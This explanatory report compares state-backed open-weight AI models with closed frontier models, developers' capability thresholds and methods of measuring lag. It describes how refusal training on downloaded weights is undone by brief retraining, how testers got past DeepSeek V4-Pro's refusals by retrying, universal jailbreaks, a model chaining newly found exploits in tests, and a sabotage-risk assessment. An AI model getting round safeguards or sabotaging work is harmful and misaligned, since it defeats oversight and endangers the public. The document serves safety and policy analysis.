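# How close state-backed open AI models have come to the frontier and to published danger thresholds

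## State-backed open models and the two distances that matter

State-backed open models are artificial intelligence (AI) models that anyone can download and whose developers receive public money, computing power, data or contracts under a national AI policy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. The index listed 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Most are data centres and supercomputers. About a third aim to build or adapt a model, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

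Companies, rather than state-backed projects, build the strongest models. American companies build the models at the closed frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date that are available only through their developer's own service. Since 2025, mostly Chinese companies have built those at the open frontier, the most capable models available for download.

### What publishing the weights changes

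A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model without the developer's help. Developers of closed models keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model. An open-weight release puts the file online, usually without the training code or data, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source".

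Developers cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the model down, and *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), acknowledges that halting downloads slows the spread, but copies on private disks remain. A developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open models itself.

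The developer also can no longer monitor users. A company that serves its own model can scan traffic for abuse, filter requests, ban accounts, and fix a flaw for everyone at once, but it can't do any of this for copies on other people's machines.

The remaining safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which is easy to undo. According to AISI, even methods designed to resist tampering fail within minutes when the model is trained further on a few dozen examples. Sometimes an attacker doesn't even need to retrain the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by trying again. The most robust defence so far is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. In joint work by AISI, the research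 group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this resisted malicious retraining more than ten times better than defences added afterwards. But a user can still supply the missing information while the model runs, for instance through a search tool.

A safety test of an open model as released gives only a lower bound on how dangerous it could be. Tse and colleagues want developers to test what a well-resourced team could make the model do by retraining it. Size offers some protection, since the largest open models need expensive hardware to run, let alone retrain. But one professional team can remove the safeguards and post the modified model, and less skilled people then only need to download it.

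Governments fund open models mainly to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. The United States and China hold about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and officials elsewhere worry about being cut off. A downloaded model keeps running whatever its developer decides, which helps explain why many governments see open weights as the most practical way to avoid lock-in with one vendor (CNAS, 2026). Open weights also let governments keep sensitive data in the country, and local universities and firms can adapt the models to languages that large companies neglect. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained from scratch in Switzerland, and it now translates confidential documents better than Llama Scout, from the American company Meta. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the CNAS index writing as consensusdrift, counts 50 government-backed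 language-model projects in an earlier edition of the index, of which 43 had released their weights or announced that they would.

### Degrees of state backing

"State-backed" covers arrangements with little in common beyond public support. In the closest arrangement, the state owns the laboratory. For example, the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models and publishes their weights, is part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council.

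South Korea runs a competition instead. In August 2025 its science ministry picked five teams to receive chips, data and help with hiring, and planned to drop one every six months; it rewarded plans to publish models openly, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. The Korea Times (2025) put the state's spending at around 200 billion won ($136 million). One contestant, the telephone company SK Telecom, released its model A.X K1 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The company received government grants for the project but bought the Nvidia training chips itself, so companies can bear a large part of the cost even in a national competition.

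India's government subsidises computing through its IndiaAI Mission. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, won 987 million rupees towards six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, the mission's largest single subsidy at the time, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*. India's Press Information Bureau gives a higher figure of 2.47 billion rupees for financial and computing support together. The mission's chief executive said the models it sponsors would be public.

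In the loosest tie, the state is an investor or customer. Mistral, a private company in Paris, has the French public investment bank Bpifrance among its shareholders and a partnership with Morocco to develop models in that country's languages. It released its latest model for download in October 2026 (Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026).

These degrees of state backing affect who answers for a release. Abu Dhabi owns the developer, South Korea and India tied their support to openness, and France probably has the least control of the four over what its developer, Mistral, publishes. The degree of backing doesn't indicate how strong a model is. Mistral has the loosest tie to a state of the four developers, yet consensusdrift calls it the nearest thing to a frontier-class open-weight laboratory outside the United States and China.

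### Two distances

Most descriptions of these models as weak compare them with the leading models. CNAS writes that all the state-backed models trained from scratch "lag far behind the frontier". About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Money Today (2026) reported that in August 2026 South Korea's science ministry was considering a major restructuring of its competition because of the significant gap to the world's best models.

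The discussion so far concerns frontier lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that matches it on the same test. Safety depends instead on threshold distance, which is how far a model's ability in one hazardous field, such as hacking or biology, is below or above a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance by a developer or government, at which stricter safeguards become necessary. It stays fixed until the developer or government revises it, unlike the frontier, which moves every few months.

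The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, makes the same distinction between "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". A government that wants to know who is closest to the most advanced AI can watch the few developers with the largest computing clusters. If it is worried about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, watching those developers is not enough, because the cost of reproducing that ability keeps falling after the first model has it. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year.

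According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), the performance a developer can buy depends on how much it spends on computation, how much computation a dollar buys, and how well its algorithms use that computation. As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead too. In the paper's illustration, a large investor reaches "Capability X" first, followed by a mid-sized developer and finally an individual, by which time the large investor is far beyond X and still in the lead.

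Suppose a closed developer's best model scores 100 points on a test of hacking skill, and the developer's top score rises by 12 points a year. A state-backed developer reaches each score exactly twelve months later. A government has set its danger threshold at 124 points.

| Time | Closed leader | State-backed follower | Frontier lag | Follower's threshold distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 88 | 12 months | 36 below |
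| After 1 year | 112 | 100 | 12 months | 24 below |
| After 2 years | 124 | 112 | 12 months | 12 below |
| After 3 years | 136 | 124 | 12 months | 0 |
| After 4 years | 148 | 136 | 12 months | 12 above |

The follower stays twelve months behind the leader, so it reaches the threshold twelve months after the leader did. This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If L(t) is the leader's score in month t, the follower's score is L(t − 12). When the leader reaches the threshold in month m, the follower's score in month m + 12 is L(m), which is the threshold.

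If the leader gains 24 points a year instead of 12 and the follower stays twelve months behind, the gap widens to 24 points, but the follower reaches 124 after two years instead of three. If the leader keeps its original pace and the lag grows by six months every year, the follower still reaches 124, after six years. It would stay below 124 permanently only if its models stopped improving before they got there.

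Real thresholds are more complicated than a fixed line at 124. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because malicious users can run it without monitoring or access controls. If the government in the example lowered its line to 118 for open models, the follower would cross after two and a half years, only six months after the leader passed 124. Tse and colleagues would also let the line depend on how well a society can defend itself, so better defences could raise it again. For some proposed thresholds, a model's score alone can't show whether it has crossed. One in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for AI that automates AI research, depends on how fast scores rise compared with an earlier pace. The threshold is five times that pace, and Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American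 company Anthropic, reached 2.7 or 3.3 times, depending on the earlier model chosen for comparison.

Rules defined relative to the frontier can miss a trailing model altogether. The framework by Tse and colleagues covers only open models that approach or match the current frontier in risky fields, and it recommends lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation, for releases well below it. That saves small developers a lot of paperwork and may be right for now. But the follower in the example is twelve months behind the leader both before and after it crosses the danger threshold, so crossing it doesn't change whether the model counts as "well below" the frontier. Under the framework, developers should also suspend any release that crosses a red line, but a developer who has run only a simplified evaluation might not find out that it has.

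The example also treats ability as a single number, but a lag measured in one field may not hold in another. AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind on hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about anything else. Pilz and colleagues add that performance tends to rise smoothly while particular abilities can appear abruptly, which makes it risky to estimate a model's distance from a danger threshold using a general score.

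A model can also cross a danger threshold without being used in an attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes between the lag between release dates, the time particular groups need to get an adequate substitute, and an attack or defence that someone has carried out. Toner uses "adaptation buffer" for the time hospitals, power companies and software makers have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. A state-backed release could end that buffer. But if a Chinese open model crossed the same threshold months earlier, the buffer had already ended, and the later release may add little danger.

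To determine whether releasing the models from France, South Korea, Japan, the Gulf and India spreads dangerous capabilities, evaluators must test the released weights in a hazardous field, with the safeguards removed, and compare the results with a written threshold. A model's place in a general ranking doesn't show whether it has reached that threshold.

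## What developers and governments have declared dangerous, and which models crossed first

Developers have written most of the capability thresholds, and governments have largely let them. EU and South Korean law single out some models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. California and the EU also expect large developers to explain their safety practices. OpenAI (2026) responded in May with a document still based on its own voluntary framework.

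*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers twelve companies, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The companies mostly worry about the same hazards. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an emerging consensus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways.

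### The wording of the thresholds

The table summarizes the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025, and the company was still applying them in September 2026.

| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
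|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Higher: replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | No threshold | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without people | High: removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates research, or delivers a generation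 of progress in a fifth of the usual time |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Acceleration: speeds AI progress well beyond historical rates. Automation: can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost |

The lower of Anthropic's two biological thresholds is about someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree who wants a known type of weapon. The higher one is about a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities that wants to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Without AI, such a team would have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can do that specialist's part of the job, from designing the agent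 to spreading it.

Google DeepMind has a single critical level that covers these weapons as well as radiological and nuclear ones. In April 2026 it added a lower "tracked" level for models that create a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm.

Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, though OpenAI gives the subject a lot of attention. Hacking ability that OpenAI would rate Critical wouldn't by itself put a model over any of Anthropic's thresholds.

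The thresholds for automated research also differ. Anthropic's threshold is two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together make a ninefold improvement. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a single year. AI must also plausibly account for much of the speed-up. OpenAI's Critical level requires about five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. A laboratory whose AI systems had tripled its pace would therefore be past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's.

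Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control, but has no separate category for automated research. Meta added loss of control when it replaced its earlier *Frontier AI Framework*. Under the earlier framework, Meta started from catastrophic scenarios and rated a model by how much it would help someone carry one out. A model that gave significant help was high risk, and one that would uniquely enable the scenario was critical. Meta promised to stop developing a critical model if it couldn't reduce the risk.

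### What a crossing requires

If OpenAI rates a model High for biology, it must secure the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. A High rating for hacking probably also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The commentary noted in 2025 that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what a Critical rating would require. OpenAI had to do so in the summer of 2026, when it already had a model in its laboratory that might be Critical.

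Anthropic has loosened its obligations. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model past the lower biological threshold only with a set of protections called ASL-3. These include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), controls on who gets exemptions, and measures against theft of the weights. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February. It still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections or better, and to extend them to more uses at the higher threshold. But it now recommends stricter measures, such as security against well-resourced attackers, for the whole industry without committing to follow them alone.

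Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer pauses to add protections while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic will delay a model that automates AI research if the company clearly leads the field, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk and it hasn't yet matched them. That's a reasonable position for a company in a race, but it gives the public less assurance than the earlier promise did.

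Google DeepMind uses an "alert threshold" to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and then prepares a response. A model that reaches that level needs a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it is released outside the company. Google DeepMind also uses a scale from the research institute RAND to recommend how well to guard the weights. It recommends slightly more than level 2 for weapons and hacking, level 3 for accelerated AI research and level 4 for full automation.

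Google DeepMind has the most explicit clause on publishing weights. It can set aside the recommended security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". So it could in principle publish the weights of a model that has crossed a critical level. It can also accept weaker security when similar models elsewhere have less protection.

Anthropic's policy deals with stolen weights and doesn't cover publishing them. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard, explaining that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards) than from theft. The same concern applies to open-weight releases, which directly give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

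OpenAI has applied its thresholds to an open release. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it retrained a copy to be as dangerous in biology and hacking as the company could make it, and concluded that even this copy stayed below its High threshold. Tse and colleagues recommend a similar test for open models.

### First crossings

The dates below come from the developers' announcements and system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. "Precautionary" means that the developer couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and applied the safeguards without establishing that it had. The table includes two later Anthropic models and one assessment of automated research to show the status of those thresholds in 2026.

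| Date | Model | Threshold | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, known biological and chemical weapons | Precautionary |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI, High for biology and chemistry | Precautionary |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI, High for hacking | Precautionary |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, automated AI research | Not crossed, but hard to rule out |
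| Spring 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta, high for biology and chemistry | Crossed before safeguards |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, Critical for hacking | Precautionary |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, Critical for hacking | Crossed |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, known biological and chemical weapons | Treated as crossed; not the first |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic, new biological and chemical weapons | Not crossed |

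A precautionary date is the earliest likely date of a crossing. The model may have crossed the threshold, or a successor may have crossed it months later. May 2025 may therefore be too early a date from which to measure how long open models take to catch up.

In a trial for Claude Opus 4's system card, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic considered this close enough to its level of concern that it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer, as High for biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had expected the rating. *Responding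 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company's models were approaching High for biology in June 2025.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which specialises in programming. As before, OpenAI lacked proof that the model had crossed the High threshold but applied the safeguards anyway.

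Astra is the clearest case of a developer moving from doubt to a definite finding. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its tighter security rules. On September 1, it concluded that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data. It built a replacement test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

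Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both. It chained the browser flaws into an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the test closely resembles the ability the threshold describes.

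OpenAI released Astra two days later, on September 3, having judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. It initially limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes protections that include training to refuse harmful requests, tests against jailbreaks, and monitoring that can stop the model when it uses tools. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of prompts designed to get around its refusals on hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model's weights were published, only the training would remain in place.

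No developer in the table has reported crossing a threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold it used at the time. But it said that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model rather than rely on that judgment alone.

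Anthropic judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 remained below its higher threshold, which concerns new biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give warning of a sudden jump. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts Opus 5.5, an earlier model, at the lower threshold. Sixteen months before, Anthropic had for the first time been unable to rule out that a model had reached that threshold.

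### Muse Spark and the decision not to publish

Before safeguards were applied, Meta's Muse Spark crossed the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons. This crossing matters more for open models than the others because Meta had a long record of publishing model weights. According to consensusdrift, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, confirmed the safety reviews and said that Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing".

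Meta released the model through its own service. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* gives the evidence behind that decision, including how Meta secures the weights. A later version, Muse Spark Contemplating, received a residual risk rating of "moderate or lower" in all three fields after Meta added its safeguards. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives this rating for the model's use as a chat interface inside Meta AI.

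The model refused 95.4 percent of dangerous requests on BioTIER, a biological test, and 99.8 percent on a test about chemical agents. These rates are good for a chat service but offer little reassurance about a downloaded copy, whose owner can retrain it to stop refusing. A rating after safeguards is therefore the wrong one to use when judging an open release, because a model that is moderate risk as a service can be high risk once it is downloaded.

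Wang's statement leaves open whether Meta could publish a modified Muse Spark, for example one without the hazardous knowledge. Meta may also have had commercial reasons to keep its best model closed. The decision affects governments that build on other developers' models. Meta's Llama family was the base in 14 of the 36 disclosed cases in which a government-backed project started from an existing open model, according to consensusdrift. If Meta keeps its future frontier models closed, those projects will have to find another base or train their own models.

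### How well the thresholds work as yardsticks

A threshold defined by uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person to do harm, is harder to apply than a fixed test score. An evaluator has to decide who the person is, what they could have done without the model, and how much extra help counts as "significant". Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind expects "some level of subjective analysis". Two careful teams could therefore test the same open model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

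Whether a model crosses a threshold depends partly on what it is compared with. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and the baseline for Anthropic's higher biological threshold is a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023. These baselines keep the threshold from rising whenever a competitor releases something dangerous, but they also allow a model to cross it while adding almost nothing to what people can already download.

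Suppose that 5 novices in 100 could complete a dangerous procedure with the tools available in 2021, 20 could do it with an existing open model, and 21 could do it with a new one. The new model's uplift over 2021 is 16 percentage points. Its marginal risk, meaning what its release adds to existing models and tools, is 1 percentage point. A "crossed" rating would reflect the uplift, but a government deciding whether the release made the world more dangerous would also need to know the marginal risk.

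Developers already use both comparisons. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels against a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release a model, it can consider whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Anthropic asks its board and an oversight trust for extra approval when such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. One danger is that each release will make the next one look harmless by comparison.

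All these thresholds also involve a conflict of interest, since the company that wants to sell a model usually decides whether it has crossed them. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several of the 2026 changes but finds that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgment, with limited external accountability. The conflict doesn't always lead to lenient ratings, however. The precautionary ratings burdened Anthropic and OpenAI before either had proof of danger, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

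Companies also rewrite the thresholds. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions of that company's policy published since May 2024. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

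Some of these revisions change which models would count as having crossed a threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher weapons threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By May 2026, the corresponding threshold covered models that could replace scarce specialists in developing new weapons. Claude Mythos 5.2 stayed below the newer threshold, but that doesn't show whether it would have crossed the older one.

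Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research again in July. A model now doesn't cross it if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. The company reasons that the threshold should catch runaway acceleration, and that a steady or slowing trend might simply continue. This is defensible, but a developer could now automate a large part of its research without crossing the threshold. Any comparison of an open model with a threshold therefore needs to include the threshold's version and date, as it would for a benchmark.

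*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that tests the biological ratings more directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. About half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

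The models of that summer were from the generation that led Anthropic and OpenAI to switch on their safeguards, but they didn't get novices through the laboratory work, so "crossed" doesn't mean that novices can now make a virus. Written plans, which Anthropic had tested with Claude Opus 4, seem to be a poor proxy for that work. Growing cells takes practice and manual skill, which good advice can only partly replace.

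But the trial can't show that the models gave no help. Only 4 of the 77 people in the AI group finished, compared with 5 of the 76 in the other group. Even if 10 people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success.

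The trial is compatible with the precautionary ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI had said they couldn't rule out significant help, and the trial's range, which reaches 2.62, doesn't rule it out either. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices a modest advantage, well short of what "crossed" suggests. The trial is weak evidence either way about the stronger models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

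## How the lag is measured, and what the measurements show

The dates when closed models crossed a threshold help in judging open models only if the lag between the two is known. Most estimates put the best open models three to seven months behind. The estimates differ mainly because analysts use different tests and different standards for how close two scores must be to count as a match.

### Matching an open model to an earlier closed one

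To calculate an open model's frontier lag, an analyst finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the same version of the same test. The lag is the time between that model's release and the date the open model's weights went online.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning author Raschka, measures the lag with the Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale. The index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and the model scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, so the lag was 64 days.

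| Open model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 175 days |

These lags are the shortest each model will have, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, which is the basis for Raschka's estimate of about three months. The date of measurement can change the result a lot. If a new open leader appeared every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would climb from 64 to 164 days before each replacement and would average 114.

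The method also measures the lag only in hindsight. On December 3 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody knows yet how long an open model will take to reach 368. If Fable 5.2 proves unusually hard to catch, three months will have been a poor forecast.

Release dates also understate the closed developers' lead. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it, and estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. An open model that is three months behind the best publicly available model can therefore be much further behind the models that closed developers have trained but not yet released.

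### How the ECI and the AA Index are built

A single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to measure a trend, because within a few years the best models all score close to the maximum. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one estimate of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The statistical method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

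A simplified version of the usual formula shows how models can be compared without a shared test. If C is a model's ability and D is a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent, and a model one unit above it should score 73 percent. Suppose model P took only an easy test and scored 50 percent, while model Q took only a hard test and scored 73 percent. A third model, R, scored 73 percent on the easy test and 50 percent on the hard one. R is then one unit above P, and Q is one unit above R, so Q is two units above P.

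The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index was new, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes about half the time.

Epoch AI takes some of the scores from other organisations' leaderboards and some from the developers. It also adjusts for guessing. On a test with four possible answers per question, random guessing earns about 25 percent, so a raw score of 25 percent becomes zero and a raw score of 70 percent becomes 60.

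ECI scores can change after a model's release because new results alter existing estimates. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.6 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 142.2 in its May 2026 table. A fair comparison between models uses scores from the same table.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AA Index) is a simpler measure, a weighted average of scores on a fixed set of tests that Artificial Analysis replaces from time to time. In version 5.0.1, four categories count for a quarter each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

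| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long office projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, workflows across business software (5%); GDP.pdf, tasks on long documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source software (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific command-line tasks (15%); CritPt v2, hard physics problems (10%) |
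| General | AA-Omniscience, factual accuracy (10%) and not making up answers (5%); HLE-Diamond, difficult reasoning and knowledge questions (10%) |

None of these tests measures how much a model would help with an attack or a weapon. The index is also mostly in English, so the main score gives little credit to a national model that is excellent in its own language. This understates the model's quality as a product, though it probably matters less for judging danger. Artificial Analysis has a separate multilingual index that includes French, Korean, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi.

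The easiest mistake to make with the AA Index is comparing scores from different versions. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes version 4.0, an average of ten benchmarks on which the leader, GPT-5.2, scored 51. Later versions use other tests, so the same model can get a very different score. Mistral released Mistral Large 3 on December 2, 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Large 3*. The model reportedly scored 23 on one version of the index and 9 on a later one, because the newer tests were harder.

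Mistral Large 4, the successor to the model that scored 23 on an earlier version, scored 26 on version 5.0. The gain over a year looks small mostly because version 5.0 has harder tests. To avoid such misleading comparisons, Raschka stores scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately in his gallery of models. If a model has no published score on version 5.0, he leaves the field empty even when he has an older score.

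### Estimates of the general lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in ability was 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with an interval from 0 to 14. Sometimes there was hardly any gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was on a par with the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

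Epoch AI repeated this measurement for January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 ECI points.

Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the closed model as "not significantly better", and the open model as having caught up, if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew from four months to six.

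The looser rule is defensible because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, the top open model in that table, scored 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), released eight and a half months apart, both fall inside that range. But the looser rule always resolves that uncertainty in the open model's favor, so six months is the better figure for when an open model had probably matched a closed one.

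The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing. Four months is well within the first estimate's interval, and Epoch AI had switched from averaging over levels of ability to averaging over days.

Other analysts get similar numbers from different data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. It calculates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can at a given time. It also finds that the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, the gap would close.

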